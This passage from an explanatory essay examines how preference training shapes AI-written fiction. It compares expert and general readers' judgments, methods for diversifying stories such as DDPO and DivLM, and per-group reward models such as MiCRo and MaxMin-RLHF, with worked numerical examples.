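Krea has not published separate results for users with different tastes, but researchers have collected such results for fiction. Studies that compare AI stories with human ones often reach opposite conclusions, and this seems to be partly because they use different judges. General readers often like the AI stories at least as much, while critics and trained writers usually prefer the human ones. So a developer who hires one of these groups to rate training data is choosing which readers the model will write for.

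### A separate model for each reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain the conflicting results by combining five earlier datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers:

| Readers | AI texts | Human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | 61 film synopses by a small language model | 61 synopses, mostly from public film databases |
| 10 crowd workers | 960 stories by ten older systems | 96 stories written for the same prompts |
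| 10 creative writing students | 60 comic stories by 12 models | 5 stories written for the same prompt |
| 6 critics and other literary experts | 120 film synopses by GPT-4 | 60 synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron |
| 7 critics and professional writers | 36 stories by three chatbots | 12 stories from *The New Yorker* |

The researchers measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, changes of mood and how predictable the words were to a language model. For each pair of texts that a reader had scored differently, the researchers subtracted one text's features from the other's. They then trained a separate random forest for each reader, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from these differences which text the reader had scored higher.

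Each forest also gives a profile of how much each feature helped with the predictions. The researchers sorted the 101 profiles into two clusters without knowing who the readers were. Most of the business students and crowd workers fell into one cluster, and most of the critics and professional writers into the other. The creative writing students were split between them.

In the general readers' cluster, sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most. These readers seem to like long, elaborate sentences with fairly easy words. In the experts' cluster, themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood mattered more. The texts experts favored covered a wider range of themes, and their mood was less cheerful and more changeable.

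The business students favored the AI text in 57.6 percent of comparisons, the creative writing students in 23.0 percent, the experts who read Pron in 13.1 percent and those who read *The New Yorker* in 2.2 percent. Each group read different stories, so these figures don't show how the two clusters would rank the same ones. The business students might also have preferred the human text if they had read *The New Yorker*.

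The clusters have a similar weakness, because a forest can only use features that differ between the texts. GPT-4's synopses were far more cheerful than Pron's (average mood scores of 0.78 and 0.05), so a critic who preferred Pron for any reason could appear to care about mood. The vocabulary result is also doubtful, because the average vocabulary scores for the business students' synopses are negative, which is impossible under the formula Marco and colleagues give. Still, the business students and the crowd workers mostly ended up in the same cluster despite reading very different texts, which suggests that the clusters partly reflect the readers.

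### The same excerpts for both groups

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had experts and general readers judge the same texts. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing. The general readers were 516 college-educated people in the United States and Britain.

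The experts wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work and a description of what should happen in the excerpt. Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they thought was better written. Three experts and 19 general readers judged each of 150 pairs, and no expert judged their own work.

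On average, the experts chose the AI excerpt 27 percent of the time and the general readers 57 percent. The experts liked Claude's excerpts much more than those of the other two models, while the general readers liked GPT-4o's and Claude's about equally.

When readers judged which excerpt was closer to the original author's style, experts chose the AI excerpt 29 percent of the time and general readers chose it 51 percent of the time. The paper describes the experts' preference for human writing as six- to eightfold, but they chose the human excerpt only about two and a half times as often as the AI one. The larger figures come from dividing the odds of choosing the human excerpt by the odds of choosing the AI one, which squares the ratio.

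### What a pooled majority would choose

If a developer pooled all the choices about writing quality, the 19 general readers would usually outvote the three experts. The table shows the pooled result and the share of experts at which the choices would split evenly. For the last row, 21 general readers and three experts judged writing from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained further on one author's books.

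| AI text | Experts who chose it | General readers who chose it | All choices pooled | Share of experts for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 56% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 57% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 46% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, trained on one author | 58% | 70% | 68% | None |

For GPT-4o and Claude, the pooled majority chose the AI excerpt, although most experts chose the human one. With β at 0.1, training would turn GPT-4o's 56 percent majority into about 12 excerpts like GPT-4o's for every one like the human writers', even though experts rejected GPT-4o's excerpts four times out of five.

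This only partly supports the claim that pooling can lose niche quality, because the experts' choices show which excerpts they preferred but not by how much. If they found the human excerpts only slightly better, following the majority's preference loses little.

The outcome also depends on the budget for raters. With eight experts per pair instead of three, the pooled majority would have narrowly rejected GPT-4o's excerpts. But each expert judgment of quality cost $7.50, which would pay a general reader for half an hour at the study's rates. A developer who wants the most choices for the money will mostly hire general readers. Training on prizes or editors' picks gives experts more weight.

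Public votes have the same problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026, in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. A developer can't give experts' votes more weight later if nobody recorded which voters were experts.

Agreement among the general readers about writing quality was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts. Some of the disagreement may reflect carelessness rather than differences in taste, although the researchers required written reasons and excluded people who rushed. Separating experts from general readers would therefore leave most of the disagreement among general readers unexplained.

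### Training on one author's books

The experts changed their verdict after the researchers further trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. The researchers bought the books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. Each copy then learned to turn the descriptions back into its author's text. This training used no readers' choices, so the developer picks an author instead of a group of raters.

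The experts now chose the AI excerpt 58 percent of the time for quality (95 percent confidence interval, 52 to 64) and 74 percent of the time for closeness to the author's style. The general readers chose it 70 percent of the time for quality and 80 percent for style. Pooling is much less of a problem here, because most readers in both groups chose the AI excerpt.

The experts' kappa for quality rose to 0.67, so they mostly agreed about each pair. Their 58 percent therefore reflects a preference for the AI excerpt in some pairs and the human excerpt in others, rather than individual indecision. The researchers used only 30 AI excerpts and compared each with three human ones. The confidence interval doesn't account for this repetition, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

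The comparison also favored the AI in some ways. The model had learned from the author's collected books, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they had already read. GPT-4o also corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the AI excerpts before anyone judged them. The task was imitation, so the result doesn't show that experts would prefer a model's own stories to those of a good writer working in their own voice.

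An earlier analysis, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), found that the groups no longer differed significantly once models were trained on one author. It used the same number of experts but only 131 general readers, and decided each pair by majority vote. With 516 readers, the 12-point gap was clear.

The majority votes also made opinion look more one-sided. Experts chose the human excerpt over the prompted AI's in 73 percent of individual judgments, but the human excerpt won the majority vote in 83 percent of pairs.

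Training a model on an author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, although the $81 covers only raw text that would still need editing into a book. Training on authors with few books worked about as well as training on prolific ones. With costs this low, a developer could offer readers a choice of many authors' styles instead of one style for everyone.

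Some styles were harder to learn than others. Readers preferred the AI excerpt for quality in 49 to 93 percent of judgments, depending on the author. For Tony Tulathimutte, who had published only two books, readers found the human imitation closer to his style 82 percent of the time. These figures combine experts and general readers, but general readers made 63 of the 72 judgments for each author, so the figures may not show which imitations experts liked.

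The method also raises legal and ethical concerns. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model on one author's copyrighted books to imitate that author should not count as fair use. They checked that their excerpts did not copy the originals, but a model that produces much more text may be harder to check. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that training on an author's books increased by 2.5 to 10.8 times the share of a test book that the model reproduced word for word.

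### Do experts have different tastes or notice more faults?

Experts may notice faults that other readers miss. If so, their judgments are evidence about a quality that most readers would care about, and developers have good reason to give them more weight. Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, makes this argument for its Hemingway-bench leaderboard, which relies on professional writers instead of casual voters. The company describes stories in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Few readers would defend that error as a matter of taste once someone pointed it out.

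The results of training on one author partly support this view. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent from the author-trained models, so the training seems to have removed much of the usual AI style that experts disliked. General readers apparently liked the change too. When the two groups were combined, readers chose the AI excerpts for quality more often after training for 24 of the 30 authors, and most of those choices came from general readers. But the training changed many things at once, so we can't tell whether both groups were responding to the same improvement.

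Clichés may be one shared fault, and their frequency explains about 16 percent of the link between the detector's scores and the experts' choices for the prompted excerpts. Much of what experts disliked is therefore still unidentified and could include matters of taste as well as faults.

Readers' written reasons are better evidence of different tastes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers often praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, while experts wrote more about voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. For one pair of excerpts, an expert praised the idiosyncratic, internet-influenced narrator in one of them. A general reader also noticed the unusual voice but didn't like it. That reader had to reread the excerpt and preferred the other for its simple language.

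Another general reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for writing long sentences. A developer who treated their length as a flaw to fix would make the imitation worse for Wallace's admirers.

The experts may have agreed more closely than the general readers because they noticed the same real faults, or because they learned similar standards in similar writing programs. All the experts were between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States. Critics with different training might agree just as closely with one another but reach different judgments.

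The question that readers answered may also have affected the results. Their instructions were to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness and choose the better written excerpt, rather than the one they would prefer to keep reading. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) asked general readers to compare ten prizewinning very short stories with GPT-4o stories on the same premises. Participants enjoyed the AI story more in 67 percent of choices. They also found it kitschier in 60 percent of choices, and in 85 percent among those who took kitsch to mean emotionally charged writing. The same person can therefore enjoy a story and recognize a weakness that a critic would object to.

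Klinge and colleagues argue that training on people's preferences pushes models towards this kind of mass appeal. This is plausible, but their experiment used only GPT-4o and didn't compare it with a version without preference training.

Short excerpts may also hide faults that general readers would notice in a longer work. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid readers compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts and preferred the human ones, praising them more for immersion and naturalness. Translation is a different task from writing a story, but the result suggests that a preference for human prose is not limited to experts.

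A more direct test would be to show general readers the passage an expert objected to, explain the objection without saying who made it, and let them choose again. If most of them changed their minds, expert ratings would help train a model for almost any reader. If most kept their original choice, expert ratings would mainly help train a model for readers who share the experts' taste, and the developer would need to know who those readers are.

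## Training for varied stories without knowing who reads them

A developer who doesn't know which readers share the experts' taste can still offer everyone several different stories and let them choose. This helps only if the stories differ, and models tend to repeat themselves. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used prompts that asked only for a story to collect 20,000 stories from four small models that were current in spring 2026, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. 88 percent of the stories contained at least one of the same 11 words, which included "Elias", "Mara" and "keeper", and 51 percent mentioned a lighthouse.

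The models can probably write more varied work than this. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models. Each model used at least 3,794 different rhyming words, but the most common 1 percent of its rhyming pairs made up 31 to 50 percent of its rhymes. In a much smaller collection of published human poems, the most common 1 percent of pairs made up 12 percent of rhymes.

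### Giving unusual winners more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed preference training so that a model learns more from unusual stories that readers liked. They start by measuring each story's deviation, its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt:

$$\delta(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

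N is the number of stories for the prompt, and d is the cosine distance between two stories' embeddings. One embedding model captures what a story is about, and another captures style, judged by whether two texts seem to be by the same person.

The researchers then rescale the deviations for each prompt so that the most typical story gets 0 and the most unusual gets 1. To combine content and style, they multiply the square roots of the two values. Finally, they scale the results so that the weights add up to the number of stories. Diversified DPO, or DDPO, multiplies the ordinary DPO loss for each pair by the weight of the chosen story:

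$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_c \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Suppose a prompt has four stories, and the developer uses only one kind of embedding:

| Story | Result | Average distance | Rescaled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Lost to Q | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
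| Q | Beat P | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| R | Lost to S | 0.45 | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| S | Beat R | 0.70 | 1 | 2.67 |

DDPO gives the unusual winner S eight times as much weight as the typical winner Q, while ordinary DPO weights the two wins equally. If P had beaten Q, the pair would have had a weight of zero, so the model would have learned nothing from it.

The researchers made the same change to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which needs no reference model. ORPO directly raises the probability of the chosen story and also compares the odds of the two stories, where odds are p/(1 − p). The diversified version, DORPO, multiplies both parts by the chosen story's weight:

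$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DORPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\delta_c \log \pi(y_c \mid x) + \lambda\, \delta_c \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The weights could raise the score of a polarizing work like story B from the earlier example. Suppose that, across many prompts, stories like B win 45.1 percent of their pairs against stories like A, and each of those wins counts eight times as much as a win for a story like A. The best fit then puts B about 1.88 points above A, instead of 0.20 below.

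But the weights would help an unpopular kind of story in the same way. If an unusual kind won only 20 percent of its pairs, an eightfold weight on those wins would still put it ahead, and it would fall behind only if it lost more than eight pairs out of nine. Real weights are often less extreme, but nothing in the loss distinguishes a story that a minority loves from one that hardly anyone likes.

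### Results on Reddit stories

Chung and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on 421,330 stories from r/WritingPrompts. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as the winner, preferring pairs at least five votes apart. At least half of the prompts had only two stories. DDPO works exactly like DPO on those prompts, because the two stories are equally far from each other and each gets a weight of 1.

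To test the models, the researchers generated four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. They measured variety by the average distance between the four stories' embeddings, and quality with a reward model trained on Reddit votes.

GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 got high quality scores but wrote similar stories. The human-written stories from Reddit scored lower but were far more varied. The version of Llama trained with DDPO on both content and style scored only slightly lower on quality than GPT-4o prompted to avoid repeating its earlier stories. Its variety in content was close to that of the human set, and its variety in style was slightly lower. However, two of the DDPO models that used only one kind of embedding scored lower on quality than ordinary DPO.

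Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four stories without knowing which model had written them:

| Comparison | DDPO had the best story | Other model had the best story | DDPO more varied | Other model more varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO and GPT-4o | 68% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| DDPO and ordinary DPO | 50% | 34% | 62% | 26% |

The evaluators couldn't decide in the remaining cases, and the difference in quality between DDPO and DPO was not statistically significant. To judge quality, the evaluators compared the best story in each set, which suits a system that lets readers choose. But they read summaries, because eight full stories would have been too much to read, so these results are weak evidence about the prose.

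Some of the variety may come from straying from the prompt. One prompt began, "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote four stories about a new leader's fears or self-doubt. DDPO wrote about a president who can't bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a young bear prince. The one-sentence summaries of the storm and diving stories mention no king, literal or metaphorical.

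The method also needs several stories per prompt. When the researchers used at most four, quality fell, perhaps because more winning stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this, as did choosing the highest-rated stories as winners, but both changes reduced the added variety.

### A model can be varied and still write badly

In a test of DDPO by other researchers, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, retrained Llama with Chung and colleagues' code. They compared it with DQO, another method that trains for quality and variety, and with their own method, DivLM. Three people rated each set of five stories from 1 to 5:

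| Method | Average embedding distance | Variety, rated by people | Quality, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 0.236 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 3.87 | 4.02 |
| DQO | 0.135 | 2.82 | 4.01 |

DDPO had the highest embedding distance and by far the lowest quality. Fewer than 2 percent of its stories were complete, and about 60 percent contained text that was not part of the story. This is not a fair test of the original model because the researchers trained on only 3,000 prompts, compared with nearly 96,000 in the original study. They also stopped every story at 700 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 500 words. The Reddit stories average about that length, so the limit probably cut off many of the generated stories. Still, the result shows that a set of stories can score well on embedding distance even when hardly anyone would want to read them.

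DivLM first trains the model on more fiction, then uses reinforcement learning to reward sets of stories that differ in genre, tone, narrative style and character names. A story earns this reward only if it passes basic quality checks, such as following the prompt and reaching an ending. When the researchers rewarded embedding distance instead, the stories were just as far apart by that measure, but a typical set covered 62 percent of the three tones (humorous, somber and neutral) instead of 83 percent. Rewarding named qualities seems to produce differences that people notice more. But the developer chose those qualities, and readers may care more about others, such as how much the narrator leaves unsaid.

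### Do raters favor typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame some of the sameness on typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They model the reward as the answer's true value plus a bonus for being likely under the base model, the model before any training on preferences:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

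With this reward, the exact solution to the RLHF problem becomes:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and training makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose two stories are equally good, and the base model writes them in a ratio of 60 to 40. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the trained model writes them in a ratio of about 15 to 1.

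The researchers estimated 0.57 from 6,874 pairs of chatbot replies that raters had judged equally correct, and 0.65 using a different base model. Both estimates are good evidence that raters prefer typical replies, but equally correct replies can differ in clarity, so part of the effect may be a reasonable preference for clear writing. The estimates also use likelihood per token, so the effect on a whole story could be quite different from the 15 to 1 in the example.

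Preferences are probably not the only cause. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and measured how surprising their stories were to a base model from the other family. When the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preference pairs, their stories became 9 percent less surprising in one family and 25 percent less surprising in the other. DPO did not reduce this surprise further, although the stories were less surprising to each family's own final model after DPO.

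Hamilton and Mimno's evidence points more towards preference data. In the training data for OLMo 3, one of the models they studied, 3.0 percent of stories in the imitation stage contained one of the 11 common words, compared with 8.0 percent of the chosen stories in the DPO stage and 10.9 percent of stories in reinforcement learning. But this does not show that raters liked the stories because they were typical, especially since lighthouse keepers called Elias are rare in published fiction.

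### Asking for several answers at once

A user can get more variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking it for several stories, say five, along with the probability of each. They argue that asking for a distribution produces something closer to the base model's full range, whereas asking for one story produces the most typical one. The user can also ask only for stories with a probability below a chosen threshold, and lower thresholds produce more unusual stories.

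*Verbalized Sampling* reports that stories had an average diversity score of 22.2 when the model wrote them one at a time, 29.6 when it wrote a list and 34.7 when it also gave probabilities. People rated the stories' variety at 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06 respectively on a four-point scale. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated their quality.

Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for probabilities worked about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. The comparison used simple questions with many possible answers and a set of more open-ended prompts.

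### Training on many valid answers

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a base model on tasks with many valid answers. It draws the tasks from more than 40 data sources and keeps some of the sources for testing. Each training example describes a task and then lists several answers, such as poems in one form or one person's survey responses, in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. It has to spread its first prediction across all the plausible answers, then narrow its later predictions as it sees more answers.

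They measure these two skills separately. Coverage is how much of the range of valid answers a model produces, which they measure by counting the different valid answers in 100 attempts. In-context steerability is how well the model uses examples in the prompt to change its predictions, for instance to match one person's opinions.

Given only a description of the task, their version of Google's Gemma gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for Google's chat version. These tasks had answers that a program could check, so the result may not carry over to stories.

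The results for steerability were more modest. Ordinary chat training often made models less steerable, and Spectrum Tuning mostly restored the base model's ability without improving on it. In predicting which chatbot reply a particular person would prefer, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma was right 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 44.6 percent for the chat version. A model that covers more answers may still not be able to tell which one a given reader wants.

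### Varied stories and satisfied readers

A reader shown several different stories may find one that suits them without first giving the developer any information. Sorensen and colleagues write that a user could "select the most interesting story" from many outputs. Variety can help even when each story is less likely to suit a reader than a typical one. Suppose four near-copies all suit the same 20 percent of readers. Four varied stories, each with the same 10 percent chance as the pictures in the Krea example, would still serve more readers, until the chance for each story fell below about 5.4 percent.

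This choice takes up readers' time. Four pictures take a few seconds to compare, but four 500-word stories take several minutes to read. Summaries would be quicker, but they leave out the prose, which may be what a reader cares about.

The bigger problem is that the developer must choose which differences to encourage without knowing which ones matter to readers. Four stories could score as varied on both embedding distance and DivLM's categories even if they all have the sentimental ending that a reader dislikes.

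The quality scores don't solve this, because they come from pooled votes or a language model. In Chung and colleagues' data, an unusual story gets extra weight only if it won more upvotes than its rival, so a minority reader benefits if other voters also liked the story. If the story got fewer upvotes, training pushes the model away from it, though only slightly when the winner was very typical. The reward model that later scored quality was trained on the same kind of votes, so it could easily miss the loss to minority readers.

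None of these studies counted how many readers found a story they liked. If the developer had recorded which reader chose each story, it could see where readers' tastes differ and vary the stories in those ways.

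## A separate score for each group of readers

A developer can also fit a separate score for each group of readers with similar tastes. In the running example, the score fitted to the fans puts story B 6 points above A, and the score fitted to everyone else puts it 1 point below. The pooled score puts B 0.20 below A, which matches neither group's preferences. The developer has to discover the groups, often from unlabeled choices, and then decide which group's score to use for each request.

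### Finding groups in anonymous choices

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that every recorded choice comes from one of K hidden groups, each with its own reward function. The chance of preferring A to B is then a weighted average of K Bradley-Terry models:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big)$$

The weight w<sub>k</sub>(x) is the chance that a choice on prompt x comes from group k. A small network called the router predicts the weights from the prompt. Training adjusts the router and the reward functions, or heads, together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An extra term in the loss favors even weights, to keep any one head from getting most of the weight.

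The heads separate because each one learns mostly from the choices it already predicts well. Suppose the model has one head for the fans of B and one for everyone else, with weights of 25 and 75 percent. When someone picks B, the chance that this person is a fan is 0.25 × 0.9975 / 0.451, or 55 percent, so 55 percent of that choice's influence goes to the fans' head. When someone picks A, only 0.1 percent does. Small random differences between the heads at the start can therefore grow until the heads represent separate tastes.

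Shen and colleagues proved that a single Bradley-Terry model, however flexible, has a higher loss than a model that is given the group that made each choice. For stories A and B, the best average loss is 0.69 for the single model and 0.44 for a model given the group. But a mixture that isn't given the group also predicts that B wins 45.1 percent of the time, so its loss is 0.69 too. On this pair, the extra heads help only if the model has information about the reader's group.

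Anonymous pairs may not be enough to find the right groups. *MoPLEx* (2026) reports that two different mixtures of k groups can produce the same data if each reader ranks no more than 2k − 1 works. Telling two groups apart would therefore require each reader to rank at least four works, more than the three that Chidambaram and colleagues proposed. MiCRo fits up to ten heads to pairs in its main tests, so it depends on further assumptions, such as all heads using the same features of the text. The heads it finds may not match real groups of people.

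### Routing by what the user asks for

The tests of MiCRo used rating criteria, such as verbosity, storytelling and humor, in place of groups of people. Shen and colleagues took two collections of rated chatbot replies, HelpSteer2 and RPR, turned the ratings on each criterion into pairs of replies, and mixed the pairs together. They left out pairs where every criterion favored the same reply, which made the criteria conflict more than in the original data. The heads were linear layers on top of an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters.

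Many of the ten heads trained on RPR duplicate each other. Six score creative replies higher and do worse than chance at predicting which reply is clearer. Three do the reverse, and only one does well on both clarity and humor. So the mixture mostly learned one large split between lively and precise replies.

A second stage trains the router to choose heads for a particular user. It uses 50 pairs per criterion, each with a sentence about what the user wants, such as clear and easy-to-follow instructions. For each pair, the Hedge algorithm shifts weight towards the heads that predicted the choice best:

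$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\, e^{-\ell_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\ell_j/\tau}}$$

Here ℓ<sub>k</sub> is the loss of head k on the pair, and a smaller τ makes the shift stronger. Suppose the fans' head and the other head start with equal weights, and a reader picks B. The loss is 0.002 for the fans' head and 1.31 for the other, so with τ at 1 the fans' head gets 79 percent of the weight. The researchers set τ to 0.001 or less, which gives nearly all the weight to the head with the lower loss. The router then learns to predict these weights from the request and the sentence, so it can weight the heads for a new user who hasn't made any choices.

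| Criterion in RPR | Single reward model | Best head | Router, 50 pairs | Router, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 68% | 90% | 63% | 67% |
| Storytelling | 84% | 88% | 75% | 80% |
| Linguistic creativity | 87% | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| Humor | 88% | 96% | 91% | – |
| Clarity | 47% | 100% | 92% | – |
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 96% | 86% | – |
| Average of all nine criteria | 66% | 92% | 82% | – |

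The figures for the best head are too high, because the researchers picked it for each criterion by its test results. The router's average of 82 percent is a fairer measure and still a large improvement. But most of the improvement came from clarity, factual accuracy and scientific rigor, where the single model did worse than guessing. The single model already favored creative replies, so users who wanted creativity or storytelling had less to gain, and with 50 pairs the router did worse for them than the single model.

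The method doesn't always have this weakness. With a reward model of 8 billion parameters, the router beat the single model by 78 to 60 percent on creativity and by 87 to 81 percent on storytelling. Each criterion had only 72 or 80 test pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. When the heads came from a much larger general collection of chat preferences, routing raised the average on RPR only from 80 to 81 percent.

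The router's task was also easier because the sentence stated the criterion outright. Many readers know which of two stories they like but can't say why, so they couldn't write such a sentence.

### Sorting the raters themselves

A developer who records which choices came from the same person can sort people instead of choices. Shirali and colleagues used pairs of such linked choices to correct DPO. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, go further and assign every rater to a group by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps:

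1. Assign each rater to the group whose reward model makes that rater's choices most probable.
2. Refit each group's reward model to the choices of the raters now in it.

Linked choices are very informative when tastes are as distinct as in the running example. Suppose a reader compares three pairs like A and B and picks the story like B each time. A fan almost always does this, but a reader who isn't a fan does it only 1.9 percent of the time. Since one reader in four is a fan, the reader who made these choices has a 94 percent chance of being one.

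In their main test, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play 60 raters, half with one set of preferences and half with another. After four rounds, the method had sorted all 60 correctly. Real readers are unlikely to split so neatly. With the same kind of simulated raters but no sorting, a single reward model trained on both groups predicted one group's choices 70 percent of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42 percent when the other group was ten times as large.

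### One story for two groups

Knowing the groups doesn't settle what to write when everyone must get the same output. Chakraborty and colleagues maximize the reward of the worst-off group, a rule they take from egalitarian theories of social choice:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the generator to raise that average. The researchers first tried this on film reviews, with 80 percent of the preferences favoring positive reviews and 20 percent favoring short ones. These preferences came from a classifier and a length rule rather than from readers. Training on the pooled preferences produced positive but long reviews, while the group-based algorithm produced reviews that were both positive and short.

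Another test compared chatbot replies with those of the starting model, using GPT-4 as the judge. When one group was ten times as large as the other, pooled training gave the smaller group a win rate of 45 to 46 percent. The worst-off rule raised that to 56 to 60 percent without any loss to the larger group. The test used only 50 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A review can be both short and positive, but neither story in the running example pleases both groups. The worst-off rule picks bland story A because B scores −1 with the majority, while A scores at least 0 with everyone. It would still pick A if 99 readers in 100 loved B, since group size doesn't affect its choice.

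*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another rule, used by a method called MinMax-DPO, which minimizes the largest regret. A group's regret is the difference between the best value it could have had and the value it gets. If the generator writes B with probability p, the fans' regret is 6(1 − p) and everyone else's is p. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 6/7. Without a drift penalty, the rules give:

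| Rule | Share of B | Value to fans | Value to others | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off group | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimize the largest regret | 86% | 5.1 | −0.9 | 0.64 |
| Maximize the mean | 100% | 6 | −1 | 0.75 |

Two rules that sound fair to minorities therefore give nearly opposite results. The regret rule favors B only because it counts the fans' 6-point gap between the stories as six times the majority's 1-point gap, although the 6 may mean only that fans choose very consistently. If the developer rescaled the scores so that each group's gap was 1 point, a model following the regret rule would write each story half the time.

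The worst-off rule also needs the same zero point for every group's scores, which readers' choices can't determine. Adding 2 to the majority's scores for both stories would change none of their choices, but under the rule the model would then write B two times in seven instead of never. The developer could instead measure each group's gain over the starting model. If that model wrote both stories equally often, the rule would leave it unchanged, because any change would make one group worse off.

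### A slate or a router

Giving readers different stories avoids most of this conflict. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* compares this to moving from an election with one winner to one with several. In the running example, offering both stories has a mean value of 1.5, compared with 0.75 for always serving B, and the developer doesn't need to know which group a reader belongs to.

A slate is worth somewhat less in practice. If readers chose as inconsistently as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, some readers in the majority would pick B, and the mean would fall to about 1.29.

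A perfect router would achieve 1.5 without making readers compare the stories. Suppose instead that it sends each reader the right story with probability q, whichever group they belong to. Fans then get an average of 6q and everyone else gets −(1 − q), so the mean is:

$$0.25 \times 6q - 0.75\,(1-q) = 2.25q - 0.75$$

The router's mean score exceeds the 0.75 from always serving B only when its accuracy, q, is above two thirds. At 80 percent accuracy the mean is 1.05, and at 60 percent it is 0.60. The threshold depends on the values in the example, but any system that guesses readers' tastes has some level of accuracy below which guessing is worse than serving everyone the same thing.

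A router can do better by weighting each mistake by the points it loses. Sending A to a fan loses 6 points, while sending B to anyone else loses only 1, so the router should send B to every reader with more than a 1 in 7 chance of being a fan. A router trained only for accuracy would send B only when that chance passed one half. With no information about the readers, it would send everyone A, which is the right story for 75 percent of them but has a mean value of 0. Sending everyone B is right for only 25 percent but has a mean value of 0.75. The accuracy figures for MiCRo count all mistakes equally, so they can't show how much its mistakes would matter to readers.

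### Readers who belong to several groups

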